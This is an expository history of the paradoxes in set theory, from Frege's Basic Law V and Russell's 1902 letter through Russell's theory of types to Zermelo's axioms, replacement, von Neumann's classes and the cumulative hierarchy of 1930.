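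Schirn finds two faults in Frege's criteria for when an expression refers. The criteria are circular, which Frege knew and apparently considered unavoidable. They also guarantee a reference for expressions built by inserting names, but not for those built by removing them. The second fault matters here because R is built by removing the name "a" from "for some concept F, a = εF and not F(a)".

The hardest part was showing that names of extensions refer. For "εF" to refer, a sentence such as "εF = εG" must have a truth value, and Frege stipulated that it has the same one as "for every x, F(x) if and only if G(x)". But "every x" includes all extensions, and the stipulation was supposed to settle which objects those are. This circularity is easy to miss when F is a predicate such as "is prime".

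The procedure is circular for R. To find out whether r falls under R, we must find out whether r is the extension of some concept that it does not fall under. R is one of the concepts we must check, since r is its extension, so we must already know whether r falls under R. Frege's stipulations do not settle the question, and his axioms imply both that r falls under R and that it does not.

Scholars still disagree about the proof in section 31. Linnebo (2004), in *Frege's Proof of Referentiality*, considers the proof incorrect but says it rests on a contextual account of reference that works for a more limited class of cases. A 2005 review of the article, listed under the same title, reports little agreement about whether the proof is valid. Russell's contradiction shows that the proof cannot have established everything Frege wanted from it, but not which step was wrong.

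Frege had also noticed that Basic Law V determines when two extensions are identical, but not whether the extension of "is prime" is identical with, say, Julius Caesar. He dealt with part of this problem in section 10 by stipulating that the True and the False are each the extension that contains only itself. Schirn argues that if the quantifiers range over all objects, as Frege often seems to intend, stipulations of this kind cannot settle every case. Any proof that all expressions refer would then be futile.

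This is some evidence for the complaint that Frege fixed his axioms before the notion of an extension was clear, since he could see that his law did not settle which objects extensions are. But it does not explain the contradiction, because the derivation in lines 1 to 8 does not depend on whether r is Julius Caesar and would still work if Frege had answered all such questions.

### Russell's discovery and the letters of 1902

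Russell found the paradox in 1901, but his recollections of the date conflict. He gave it as June in one account, spring in another, and May in a third.

Russell believed that there is a class of everything, although Cantor's theorem rules one out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs how this conflict could have led him to his paradox. He considered a mapping that sends each class to itself and anything that is not a class, such as a teacup, to the class containing only that thing.

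Following Cantor's proof, we then collect everything that does not belong to the class assigned to it. We leave out the teacup, which belongs to the class containing only that teacup, and we include a class exactly when it is not a member of itself. The result is the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. By Cantor's argument the assignment misses this class, yet it cannot miss any class, because it assigns every class to itself. Russell could now drop the assignment and simply ask whether the class is a member of itself. Unlike the arguments about the greatest cardinal and the greatest ordinal, this argument needs no theory of infinite numbers.

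On 16 June 1902 Russell wrote to Frege and described the paradox in two forms. One concerned the predicate of being a predicate that cannot be predicated of itself, and the other the class of classes that are not members of themselves. Russell concluded that "under certain circumstances a definable set does not form a whole".

Frege had an answer to the version of Russell's paradox about predicates. As Kevin Klement explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frege's concepts are incomplete until they have an argument, so a first-level concept cannot be its own argument. Similarly, one can take the square root of the square root of 16, but not the square root of the function "square root". But Frege treated the extensions of concepts as objects, on the same footing as teacups and numbers, so it makes sense to ask whether the extension of a first-level concept falls under that concept.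 The paradox can therefore be restated with extensions in place of concepts, even though no concept can apply to itself.

In his reply, Frege restated the paradox in terms of his own system, as a question about a concept whose extension does not fall under it. He told Russell that Basic Law V seemed to be false, and that section 31 did not give a meaning to all his combinations of signs. Russell later called Frege's dedication to truth "almost superhuman".

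Ernst Zermelo found a similar contradiction independently, but the date is uncertain. Heinz-Dieter Ebbinghaus and Volker Peckhaus put it between 1897 and 1902, so he may have preceded Russell by some years. Akihiro Kanamori thinks it could easily have been as late as 1902. According to Bernard Linsky, Zermelo's argument differed from Russell's in small but significant ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody except Russell thought such arguments very important until people realized how badly they damaged Frege's foundations.

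Cantor had found the diagonal argument in 1891, and Basic Law V conflicts with it directly, so it is hard to excuse the axiom by saying that nobody in 1893 had the means to test it. Someone still had to apply the argument to all objects at once and see the result as a problem, as Russell did.

### The repair that failed

Frege hurriedly wrote an appendix for the second volume. He began it by saying that hardly anything "more unwelcome can befall a scientific writer" than to see a foundation shaken when the work is finished (translation quoted by MacTutor). He asked whether every concept has an extension and, if not, how we can recognize the exceptions. He also asked whether concepts with the same extension always apply to the same things.

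His repair kept an extension for every concept, but weakened what follows when two extensions are identical. When we compare two concepts, we are to ignore whether their own extensions fall under them:

εF = εG if and only if, for every x other than εF and εG, F(x) if and only if G(x).

This blocks the derivation above at line 4. From εR = εF we can now conclude only that objects other than r fall under R exactly when they fall under F, but line 5 follows only if this also holds for r. The repair also changes comprehension. The members of an extension are now the things that fall under the concept, except the extension itself, so no extension is a member of itself.

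The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s and Russell’s Ways Out of the Paradox* explains that the repair fails because the new law leads to a contradiction if there are at least two objects. The philosopher W. V. Quine published a proof of this in 1955, and Peter Geach published another in 1956. Geach credited the core of the argument to the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski, whose work Bolesław Sobociński had written up in 1949.

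We can see why by counting concepts again. Suppose there are exactly two objects, a and b, and therefore four concepts. If two of these concepts had different extensions, one extension would be a and the other b. The repaired law would then exempt both objects from the comparison, leaving no object on which the concepts could differ, so it would make their extensions identical, which is a contradiction. Hence all four concepts must share one extension, say a. The law then requires that either all four apply to b or none do, but some apply to b and others do not.

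Adding more objects does not help. Two concepts that share an extension can differ only on that one object, so at most two concepts can share it. Three objects can therefore be the extensions of at most six concepts, but there are eight. The gap grows with each added object, and Cantor's theorem rules out infinite domains.

The repaired law is true if only one object exists. There are then two concepts, both have that object as their extension, and the law exempts it from the comparison. The philosopher Roy Cook proved in 2019 that the law allows at most one object in Frege's own system as well. But Frege's system can prove that the True and the False are two different objects, so it is inconsistent with the repaired law, which was supposed to provide for infinitely many numbers.

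Frege designed the repair to block the contradiction Russell had shown him. According to Klement, he was never entirely happy with it and abandoned it before others discovered the new contradiction. He eventually concluded that logicians would have to do without classes, although much of his arithmetic turned out not to need Basic Law V.

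## Russell's theory of types, 1903–1926

Frege eventually gave up classes. Russell, who also believed that arithmetic is part of logic, spent five years looking for a system that kept arithmetic but avoided the contradiction. As Urquhart recounts in *Russell's zigzag path to the ramified theory of types*, Russell began and ended the search with a theory of types, which sorts things into levels and bars any sentence from covering all levels at once. He accepted it reluctantly because he thought that "every x" in a law of logic should cover everything.

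### The appendix of 1903

Russell sketched the first version of his theory of types in an appendix to *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903). It held that a condition such as "x is a man" is meaningless, rather than false, for things outside a certain range. Individuals form the lowest type, followed by classes of individuals, then classes of those classes, and so on.

Russell left some things outside this series of types. Like Frege, he took the number two to be the class of all pairs, and since there are pairs at every level, he made the numbers a separate type. He saw that this caused trouble even for 0, because each type has its own empty class.

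He also did not divide propositions, the things that sentences express, into types, which led to another contradiction. For any class m of propositions, there is a proposition that every member of m is true. Different classes give different propositions. Let w be the class of all such propositions that do not belong to the class they are about. Then the proposition that every member of w is true belongs to w if and only if it does not. Russell considered dividing propositions into types but rejected the idea as "harsh and highly artificial".

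### Three ways to restrict classes

Russell's *On Some Difficulties in the Theory of Transfinite Numbers and Order Types*, read to the London Mathematical Society in December 1905, compared three other solutions. By then he had found a general pattern in the contradictions. A property produces one if, given any class of things with the property, we can define a further thing that has the property and lies outside the class. For example, given any initial run of ordinals, we can define the next one. Similarly, if every member of a class is a class that is not a member of itself, then the class containing them is not a member of itself either, so it is a further example. We can never gather all the things with such a property into one class, because we could then use that class to define another thing with the property.

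Russell called his first candidate the zigzag theory. In this theory, every fairly simple condition determines a class, but conditions that are "complicated and recondite" do not. "X is not a man" is simple, so it determines a class, although all but finitely many things belong to it. The theory therefore allows a class of everything, and it allows numbers as classes of classes. But Russell could not say which conditions are simple enough. His only guide in choosing axioms was to avoid contradictions, which he thought inadequate because further deductions might always reveal new ones.

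In working notes from October and November 1904, which Urquhart describes, Russell tried one set of axioms after another. On sheet 752 he proved a result he needed in order to treat all the subclasses of a class as a class. Within ten sheets the result had led to a contradiction, and he wrote "Everything now is chaos". Exact axioms helped him here because vaguer ones would have taken longer to fail, and because he had not published them or built anything on them.

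The second candidate, limitation of size, forbids classes that are too large. It rules out a class of everything and, for any class u, a class of everything outside u. It also rules out numbers as Russell defined them, because the number 2, for example, is the class of all pairs, and there are at least as many pairs as there are things. Russell found the theory plausible but complained that it does not settle how far the series of ordinals goes. Even ω, the first infinite ordinal, might be too large, and then every class would be finite. Further axioms could settle this, and Zermelo began to supply them in 1908.

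The third candidate, the no-classes theory, does not assume that classes exist and treats sentences about them as abbreviations for sentences about other things. Any mathematics that can be restated this way is unaffected by doubts about classes. Russell thought that ordinary arithmetic, analysis and geometry could be restated, in a roundabout form, but he could not prove the existence of all of Cantor's ordinals. In February 1906 he added a note to the paper saying that he now felt "hardly any doubt" that the no-classes theory was the complete solution.

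### Why substitution failed

Russell's version of the no-classes theory relied on substitution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the proposition that John Lennon was a member of the Beatles. Replacing Lennon gives a true proposition for Paul McCartney, George Harrison and Ringo Starr and a false one for anyone else. We can therefore say who the Beatles were using only a pair, made up of a proposition and the constituent to be replaced, without supposing that the class of Beatles is a further object. Russell's theory does not treat such a pair as a single thing, so we cannot put it in Lennon's place, and we cannot even ask whether a class is a member of itself.

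However, propositions were still single things. For each pair, there is a proposition stating what results from a particular substitution in it, and different pairs give different propositions of this kind. Such a proposition can therefore represent its pair, much as an extension represented a concept in Frege's system. A proposition may represent a pair without belonging to the "class" that the pair replaces. This condition itself gives a pair, and the proposition that represents this new pair meets the condition if and only if it does not. Russell had removed classes from his theory but still had Frege's problem, because propositions could play the role that extensions had played.

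According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this paradox led Russell to alter the substitutional theory and then to abandon it. Urquhart gives more weight to the ancient paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that Cretans always lie. Russell wanted one solution for all the paradoxes, and a theory in which "every proposition" covered all propositions could not resolve the Epimenides paradox.

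### The vicious circle principle and simple types

Russell published a new system in 1908 and developed it with the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead in *Principia Mathematica* (three volumes, 1910–1913). In *The Theory of Logical Types*, a chapter of its introduction, they attribute all the paradoxes to a single mistake, which the vicious circle principle forbids: "Whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection."

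They apply this to what Russell called propositional functions, which are expressions like "x is human" that yield a proposition once x has a value. We can understand "Socrates is human" without thinking about the function, but the function is not definite until its values are. No value of the function may therefore involve the function itself, so we cannot substitute "x is human" for its own x. The result would not be a statement, so it could not be false. Klement notes that this is not how things seem at first, since most people would think it true that the property of being a cat is not a cat.

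The part of the system that deals with Russell's class is now called the simple theory of types. It is easiest to state for classes, although *Principia* treats sentences about classes as abbreviations of sentences about propositional functions. As in the 1903 sketch, the types run upwards, starting with type 0 for individuals. The expression "x ∈ y" is a sentence only if the type of y is exactly one higher than the type of x. "Socrates is a member of the class of philosophers" meets this requirement, since Socrates has type 0 and the class has type 1. The expression "x is a member of x" never meets it, because nothing has a type one higher than its own. Russell's condition, "x is not a member of x", fails for the same reason, so it is ungrammatical and cannot define a class.

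Much of Frege's principle survives, since every grammatical condition still defines a class. As the encyclopedia article *Type Theory* explains, simple type theories usually include a comprehension principle for each type, by which any formula defines a set, of a higher type, containing the things of the given type that satisfy it. Cantor's theorem no longer leads to a contradiction, because there can be more classes of individuals than individuals if the classes don't have to be individuals themselves.

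### Orders

Simple types do not prevent every violation of the vicious circle principle. A property's type depends on what it applies to. "Is patient" and "has every property that good teachers share" both apply to people, so they have the same type. But if "every property" includes the second property itself, we may have to know whether someone has that property before we can find out whether she has it. Frege's stipulations about extensions were circular in a similar way.

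Russell therefore divided the properties within a type into orders. "Is patient" is a first-order property. "Has every first-order property that good teachers share" is second-order because it refers to all first-order properties, and a property that refers to all second-order properties is third-order. Any statement about "every property" must specify an order. A theory with orders as well as types is called ramified.

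Propositions also have orders, and this answers the Epimenides paradox. Suppose Epimenides asserts only that every proposition he asserts is false. He has to specify an order, so his assertion might become "every first-order proposition I assert is false". This is a second-order proposition, so it does not apply to itself. It is true, because he has asserted no first-order propositions. Whitehead and Russell divided truth in the same way. "Socrates is human" can have "first truth", and a general proposition has "second truth" if all its instances have first truth.

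### The price in arithmetic and analysis

In the theory of types, each number has many versions. A pair of people has type 1, so the class of all such pairs has type 2. A pair of classes of people has type 2, so the class of all those pairs has type 3. We therefore need one number 2 for counting people and another for counting classes of people, and we cannot state that the two are equal. Whitehead and Russell hid this duplication by writing "2" without its type, so that one proof would work for every suitable type. Urquhart calls this a simple device, but he says that the definition of number, which Russell had tried hard to preserve, did not survive in its original sense.

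Types also made it impossible to prove that there are infinitely many numbers. Frege could count the numbers themselves. Since 0, 1, 2 and 3 are four things, there is a number 4, and so on. This fails if numbers belong to a higher type than the things they count. If there were only three individuals, no class of individuals would have four or five members, so 4 and 5 would both be the empty class and therefore equal. Higher types only postpone the difficulty, because three individuals give eight classes and those give 256 classes of classes, but the number is finite at every type. Whitehead and Russell therefore needed an axiom of infinity, which states that there are infinitely many individuals. They did not assert it, but made it an explicit hypothesis of the theorems that depend on it. This was scrupulous, but it weakened the claim that arithmetic is logic, since the number of things that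 exist does not seem to be a matter of logic.

Orders also limited proof by induction. Frege and Russell defined a natural number as anything that has every property that belongs to 0 and passes from each number to the next. This definition justifies induction, in which we conclude that every natural number has a property by showing that 0 has it and that it passes from each number to the next. In the ramified theory, the definition can cover only properties of one fixed order. The property of being a natural number then has a higher order, so the definition no longer justifies induction for it. Urquhart cites a proof by John Myhill that ordinary number theory cannot be derived under these restrictions.

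Calculus loses the least upper bound theorem, one of its basic theorems. By this theorem, for every non-empty set of real numbers that has an upper limit, there is a smallest number that no member exceeds. For the numbers 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on, that number is √2. One common proof treats each real number as the class of fractions below it, and takes the bound to be the class of fractions that lie below some number in the set. But "some number in the set" involves all real numbers of a given order, so the set still has a bound, but one of a higher order than its members. A proof that uses the theorem repeatedly may need still higher orders.

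### The axiom of reducibility

To recover these results, Russell added the axiom of reducibility. Under this axiom, for every propositional function there is another, of the lowest order its arguments allow, that is true of exactly the same things. In the example about teachers, the axiom guarantees a first-order property that belongs to exactly those people who have every first-order property that good teachers share. Nobody has to be able to specify this property. The axiom also guarantees a definition of the lowest order for the class of fractions, so the least upper bound is an ordinary real number again.

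Critics called the axiom of reducibility ad hoc. It does not look like a law of logic, and its only obvious merit was that it restored the theorems that Russell's orders had taken away. In *Principia*, Whitehead and Russell conceded that it is hardly self-evident, but replied that the grounds for any axiom are largely inductive. Many nearly certain propositions follow from this one, nothing that is probably false seems to follow from it, and they knew of no equally plausible way to get the same results. This is a reasonable account of how people come to trust axioms, but Frege's Basic Law V would have passed the same test until 1901, since arithmetic followed from it and nobody had derived anything false. By 1919 Russell saw no reason to think reducibility logically necessary.

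Others objected that the axiom of reducibility defeats its own purpose. Either it brings the paradoxes back and should be rejected, or the system amounts to the simple theory of types and the orders were unnecessary. Leon Chwistek and Irving Copi argued that it does bring back paradoxes such as that of Epimenides. Urquhart sides with Myhill, who defended Russell. The axiom provides a property that is true of the same things as the original but need not be the same property. Someone who asserts a second-order proposition has not thereby asserted a first-order proposition with the same truth value. Orders therefore still matter when we reason about what people assert or believe, but not when we care only about which things fall under a property, as we usually do in ordinary mathematics.

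### Ramsey's division of the paradoxes

In 1925–26 Frank Ramsey proposed dropping the orders from mathematics. He argued that Russell had been trying to solve two different problems with one theory. Russell's paradox and the paradox of the greatest ordinal use only logical and mathematical terms, such as "class" and "member". The paradox of Epimenides also needs the notion of asserting something false. Another paradox of this second kind depends on what counts as a definition in English, because the phrase "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty English words" appears to define that number in fourteen words. Ramsey thought that paradoxes of the second kind might come from "faulty ideas concerning thought and language", in which case mathematicians need not change their axioms to avoid them.

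Simple types are enough to block the set paradoxes. Without orders, induction and the least upper bound theorem hold in their usual form, and the axiom of reducibility is unnecessary. The theory still needs the axiom of infinity and still has a separate number 2 at each level.

Ramsey also had to explain why a property that mentions all properties is harmless. Having every first-order property on some list amounts to having the first one, and the second, and so on. We can write this out for a short list without the word "every", and nobody would say the result has a higher order. We cannot write it out for an infinite list, but Ramsey considered this "logically a mere accident". Russell had thought almost the opposite in 1904, when he argued that any complex we can grasp has finitely many constituents. Urquhart thinks Russell was seeking a theory of the concepts that human beings can apprehend.

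Urquhart does not accept Ramsey's division as it stands. Later logicians made the notions of syntax and truth as exact as any other part of logic, so the paradoxes that involve them are not merely about empirical facts of language. All the paradoxes also involve a diagonal argument, which gives some support to Russell's wish for a single solution. Ramsey's practical conclusion still holds, because a mathematician can work in a language with no words for truth or definition.

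### Harmless circles

The dispute over orders is partly about whether defining a class creates it. If it does, a definition that refers to a collection containing the class is circular. The logician Kurt Gödel objected to Russell in 1944 that if the class exists anyway, the definition only picks it out. Quine gave an everyday example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. We can identify the most typical Yale man by comparing everyone's scores with the average, even though the average includes his own scores.

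Whitehead and Russell knew that their principle ruled out more than paradoxes, and they admitted that arguments which violate it often reach true conclusions. For example, every proposition is either true or false, and since this law is itself a proposition, we might infer that it is true or false. *The Theory of Logical Types* calls this inference a fallacy. The law has to be stated separately for each order, and no version applies to itself. Whitehead and Russell treat the sceptic who claims to know nothing similarly. His opponents think they refute him by asking whether he knows that he knows nothing. On Whitehead and Russell's theory, his claim is meaningless until he limits the propositions it covers, and once he does, it is no longer one of them.

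The restriction even prevents us from stating "No class is a member of itself" in the language of the simple theory of types. The sentence sounds like a summary of that theory, but it contains the forbidden expression. A grammatical rule of this kind is useful because a clerk can apply it without knowing which sentences are dangerous. For the same reason, it excludes safe sentences with the same form as dangerous ones.

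The theory of types excludes some useful kinds of self-application. For example, a computer program that counts the characters in any file can count those in its own. Urquhart points out that algorithms that operate on algorithms, including themselves, are central to the general theory of computation. He suggests that such mathematics is perhaps most natural in a language without types, but agrees with Russell that the foundations of logic need types in some form unless someone finds radically new ideas.

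## Zermelo's axioms and the layered universe of sets, 1904–1930

Russell's theory of types makes it ungrammatical to ask whether a set is a member of itself. In 1908, the year Russell published that theory, Ernst Zermelo published axioms that allow the question but limit which sets exist. Today's standard set theory grew out of these axioms, which Zermelo wrote during a dispute over one of his proofs.

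### The well-ordering proof and its critics

Cantor believed that every set can be well-ordered, but his argument relied on picking elements one after another without end. Zermelo published a proof in 1904 that avoids this. He assumed that for any set M there is a function that assigns to each non-empty subset of M a member of that subset. The axiom of choice is a version of this assumption.

Suppose M is {a, b, c}, and the function picks b from M, a from {a, c} and c from {c}. This puts M in the order b, a, c, in which each element is the one the function picks from what the earlier elements leave. For an infinite M, Zermelo considered all the well-ordered subsets of M that follow this rule. Given any two of them, one continues the other, so their union is the largest such subset. If it left out part of M, the function would pick an element from the remainder, and adding that element at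 the end would give a larger subset that follows the rule. The largest one must therefore contain all of M.

The proof caused an outcry, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zermelo’s Axiomatization of Set Theory* (2013). The French mathematician Émile Borel objected that Zermelo gave no rule for the choices. From infinitely many pairs of shoes, for example, we can choose all the left shoes, but no such rule works for pairs of identical socks. Giuseppe Peano rejected the assumption because he could not derive it from his own logical principles. Other critics thought the proof came too close to the Burali-Forti paradox, which also involves adding one more item to a well-ordered series that was supposed to be complete. This last complaint has some merit, according to the entry, because Zermelo had not stated which principles about sets he was using.

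Zermelo answered in 1908 with a new three-page proof and seventeen pages of replies. He told Peano that nobody can draw up a complete list of principles without inspecting the mathematics people actually do, and he listed seven problems that he thought required the axiom of choice. He compared the axiom to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers keep although they cannot prove it from the others. The new proof works downwards from M by removing chosen elements, so it does not even appear to build a series that might outgrow M.

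### Defending a proof and excluding the paradoxes

Zermelo submitted his full list of axioms two weeks after this second proof. The historian Gregory Moore has argued that Zermelo mainly wanted to protect his proof, and with it the axiom of choice, from the critics. Many other accounts explain the list by the paradoxes alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Set Theory*, for example, describes an axiomatic approach that "arose from the discovery of Russell’s paradox".

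Akihiro Kanamori's work fits Moore's account better than the usual one. In *The Mathematical Import of Zermelo's Well-Ordering Theorem*, Kanamori (2014) describes set theory as developing through "a progression of mathematical moves" and considers many of the foundational claims made for it exaggerated. Another influence on Zermelo was David Hilbert, who held that a mature mathematical theory must be presented through axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heinz-Dieter Ebbinghaus's biography of Zermelo makes very clear how firmly Zermelo belonged to Hilbert's circle in Göttingen.

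The controversy over Zermelo's proof best explains when he published his axioms. He had found his own version of Russell's contradiction by 1902 but published no axioms until critics had attacked the proof, and the principles he listed for his second proof all reappear among the axioms. The paradoxes explain why he could not simply assume that every condition determines a set. He wrote in his introduction that the principles must be narrow enough to exclude all contradictions and wide enough "to retain all that is valuable in this theory". His motives of defending the proof and avoiding the paradoxes are hard to separate, because some critics suspected that the proof itself led to a paradox.

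### The axioms of 1908

Zermelo assumed a domain of objects, some of which are sets. He also allowed objects that are not sets, which, as Diagonal Argument's *Set Theory Jottings 11. Zermelo to the Rescue! (Part 2)* (2025) notes, the standard modern theory leaves out. He then gave seven axioms:

- Extensionality: sets with the same members are identical.
- Elementary sets: there is an empty set, and for any objects a and b there are sets {a} and {a, b}.
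- Separation: for any set, the members that meet a given "definite" condition form a set.
- Power set: all the subsets of a set form a set.
- Union: all the members of a set's members form a set.
- Choice: for any set of non-empty sets that have no members in common, there is a set with exactly one member from each.
- Infinity: there is a set that contains the empty set and, whenever it contains a, also contains {a}.

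Separation replaces unrestricted comprehension. For any set A and any definite condition φ, there is a set y such that, for every x,

x ∈ y if and only if x ∈ A and φ(x).

The only change is the added requirement that x belong to A. Frege's system had one extension for "is not a teacup", which contained everything except teacups. Zermelo's system has many sets of non-teacups, such as the set of things in this room that are not teacups, but it need not have a set of all non-teacups. Non-teacups can only be separated from a set that already exists, and the other axioms supply such sets only by specific steps, such as pairing two objects or taking all the subsets of a set.

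### Russell's argument inside a set

We can now repeat Russell's argument with a set A that we already have. By separation, there is a set B containing exactly those members of A that are not members of themselves.

Suppose that B is a member of A. Then B meets the first requirement for belonging to B, so only the second matters, and B belongs to B if and only if it does not. This is a contradiction, so B is not a member of A. B is therefore not a member of itself either, since all its members come from A. This does not lead to a contradiction, because B fails the first requirement for belonging to B.

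For example, let A be the set {∅, {∅}}, whose members are the empty set and the set containing only the empty set. Neither is a member of itself, so B contains both and equals A. Since A is not one of its own two members, B is not a member of A.

Since A could be any set, no set contains everything. Frege could not use the contradiction to reject an assumption, because his axioms already implied that Russell's set exists. Zermelo's axioms do not imply that there is a set of everything, so he could assume one, derive the contradiction, and reject the assumption. Russell, who believed in a universal set, had in effect concluded that its subset B does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a consistent position, so we cannot decide from the contradiction alone whether to give up the universal set or separation.

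Zermelo did not discuss the Burali-Forti paradox in detail, since his system had no general notion of an ordinal with which to state it. He also admitted that he had not been able to prove his axioms consistent, "though this is certainly very essential", and could only point out that the known contradictions disappeared. The missing proof was a serious gap by the standards of Hilbert, who thought that only a consistency proof shows that the objects described by a set of axioms exist. Gödel proved in 1931 that the consistency of Zermelo's axioms could not be proved from the axioms themselves unless they were inconsistent.

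While working on his zigzag theory, Russell had thought it inadequate to choose axioms merely because they avoid contradictions. Zermelo partly did this, but he was also guided by the proofs that mathematicians already accepted. Unlike Frege in 1893, he knew of several contradictions against which he could check his axioms. He used the diagonal argument, which had shown Basic Law V to be inconsistent, to prove one of his first theorems.

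### What counts as a definite condition

Separation applies only to "definite" conditions. Zermelo called a condition definite if the basic relations of the domain (membership and identity), together with the axioms and the laws of logic, determine whether each object meets it. He wanted to exclude conditions such as "is definable in fewer than twenty English words", which lead to paradoxes about language. But he did not explain how to get from the basic relations to a particular definite condition, so readers could not always tell whether separation applied.

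Henri Poincaré thought separation might not be safe even for ordinary conditions. In 1909 he compared the given set to a wall that Zermelo had built to keep intruders out, and complained that Zermelo had not checked whether some were already inside. Like Russell, Poincaré blamed the paradoxes on circular definitions, which separation still permits. Zermelo answered such objections much as Gödel later answered Russell, by arguing that a definition only picks out an object, whose existence has to follow from the axioms. He added that mathematicians already accept definitions of this kind, such as that of the least upper bound.

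Hermann Weyl in 1910 and the Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem in 1922 proposed the now standard definition, that a condition is definite if a first-order formula expresses it. Such a formula combines statements of the forms x ∈ y and x = y using "not", "and", "or", "if", "every" and "some". "Every" and "some" apply only to the objects of the domain, not to conditions or concepts. For example, "x has exactly one member" becomes "there is a y such that, for every z, z ∈ x if and only if z = y". The language has no words for truth or definability, so the linguistic paradoxes cannot arise in it.

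On this reading, separation is infinitely many axioms, one for each formula, all of which can be recognized mechanically by their form. Zermelo's 1908 theory was not yet a formal system in the strict sense, because no mechanical test could decide what was definite. Frege's 1893 system had been much more exact, though it was inconsistent. The vagueness of Zermelo's axioms let Weyl and Skolem make them more precise later without giving up the theorems, though it did not make the axioms true.

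Zermelo rejected the proposal, partly because the definition of a formula relies on the notion of a finite number of steps, which he thought set theory should explain and not assume. His other reason was a theorem of Skolem's. If first-order axioms are true in an infinite domain, they are also true in some domain whose objects can be listed as first, second, third and so on. This applies even to the axioms of set theory, which prove that the real numbers cannot be listed. There is no contradiction, because the list exists only outside the domain, and the theorem about the real numbers rules out such a list only among the sets inside it. But first-order axioms therefore cannot guarantee a domain as large as Cantor had intended. Zermelo preferred a version of separation that covers every possible selection of members, whether or not a formula expresses it.

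### Replacement

Zermelo wanted set theory to explain number, order and function, but he had no general definition of a function. Functions are easy to describe as sets of ordered pairs, but sets have no order, so {a, b} and {b, a} are the same set. In 1921 Kazimierz Kuratowski solved the problem by defining the ordered pair (a, b) as the set {{a}, {a, b}}. Under this definition, (1, 2) is {{1}, {1, 2}} and (2, 1) is a different set, {{2}, {1, 2}}.

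The axioms were also too weak in one respect. They imply that there is a set of natural numbers, a power set of that set, a power set of the power set, and so on. But Abraham Fraenkel and Skolem independently pointed out in the early 1920s that the axioms do not imply that there is a set containing all the items in this series. Cantor's theory requires such sets, because in it the alephs with finite indices (ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on) are followed by ℵ_ω.

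Both men proposed a further axiom, replacement. Under this axiom, if a rule assigns exactly one object to each member of a set, the assigned objects form a set. Here we assign the set of natural numbers to 0, its power set to 1, the next power set to 2, and so on. Since 0, 1, 2, … form a set, so do the objects assigned to them.

"Rule" now needed the same clarification as "definite". Fraenkel defined it so narrowly that his version of replacement followed from his version of separation and added nothing. The version usually adopted is Skolem's, in which a rule is a first-order formula that relates each object to exactly one object. Zermelo at first had doubts about replacement but included a form of it in his new axioms of 1930. The modern theory is called Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, and ZFC when it includes the axiom of choice.

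Replacement also let mathematicians develop Cantor's theory of ordinals from the axioms. John von Neumann defined each ordinal as the set of the ordinals before it, so that 0 is the empty set, 1 is {0}, 2 is {0, 1}, and ω is {0, 1, 2, …}. Zermelo had developed this definition by 1916, but, as von Neumann later explained, proving that every well-ordered set has a matching ordinal requires replacement. With replacement, the Burali-Forti argument becomes a proof that the ordinals do not form a set.

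### Von Neumann's limitation of size

Von Neumann's system of 1925, which logicians now usually describe in terms of classes, also included collections that are not sets. Some classes are too large to be sets, and these cannot be members of anything. There is a class of all sets that are not members of themselves, but it is not a set, so it is not a member of itself.

Cantor's inconsistent multiplicities were similar to von Neumann's classes that are not sets, but Cantor had no general test for them. Von Neumann supplied one by turning the idea of limitation of size into an axiom. Under this axiom, a class fails to be a set exactly when some function maps it onto the class of all sets, meaning that every set is the function's value for at least one member of the class.

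This axiom implies replacement. Suppose a rule assigns an object to each member of a set A, and the assigned objects are too many to form a set. Then some function maps them onto all sets. Applying the rule and then this function would map A onto all sets, so A would not be a set, which contradicts our assumption.

It also implies the axiom of choice. The ordinals do not form a set, so some function maps them onto all sets. We can well-order all the sets at once by giving each set the smallest ordinal that the function maps to it. We can then choose the member with the smallest ordinal from any non-empty set. The axiom thus provides the step that Zermelo had found missing in Cantor's argument for well-ordering.

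However, the axiom does not determine how many sets there are, because it only compares each class with the class of all sets. It would hold even if every set were finite and built up from the empty set, since every infinite class would then be as large as the class of all sets. The theory therefore still needs a separate axiom of infinity, which answers Russell's worry about ω.

### The stages of 1930

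In 1930 Zermelo published a new system of axioms and described the domains in which they hold. He added the axiom of foundation, which rules out circles of membership, such as a set that is a member of itself. It also rules out endless sequences in which each set is followed by one of its members.

Under these axioms, sets form a cumulative hierarchy. If we leave out objects that are not sets, stage 0 is empty, and each following stage contains every set whose members all belong to the stage before.

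| Stage | Number of sets | New sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 1 | ∅ |
| 2 | 2 | {∅} |
| 3 | 4 | {{∅}} and {∅, {∅}} |
| 4 | 16 | 12 more |
| 5 | 65,536 | 65,520 more |

If a stage has n sets, the next has 2ⁿ, because each set in the next stage either includes or leaves out each of the n sets. The number of sets in stage 6 has 19,729 digits. Stage ω comes after all the finite stages and gathers everything formed so far. All of those sets are finite, and the first infinite ones appear at the next stage. The stages continue in this way through the ordinals.

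The stages resemble Russell's types, but they accumulate, so a set can have members from several levels, and they continue past the finite levels. Because every set appears later than its members, no set is a member of itself. Russell's set of all sets that are not members of themselves would therefore have to contain every set, but there is no stage at which all sets are available. Separation had already removed the contradiction in 1908 by turning Russell's argument into a proof that no set contains every set. Foundation could not have removed it, because adding an axiom never makes an inconsistent system consistent.

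Zermelo described a series of universes of sets, not a single one. Kanamori, in *Zermelo 1930a*, calls this picture a "procession of natural models", each a domain in which the axioms are true. Apart from the objects that are not sets, each domain consists of the stages up to an inaccessible cardinal. Such a cardinal is too large to reach from below by taking power sets or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. Each domain is a set in the next one.

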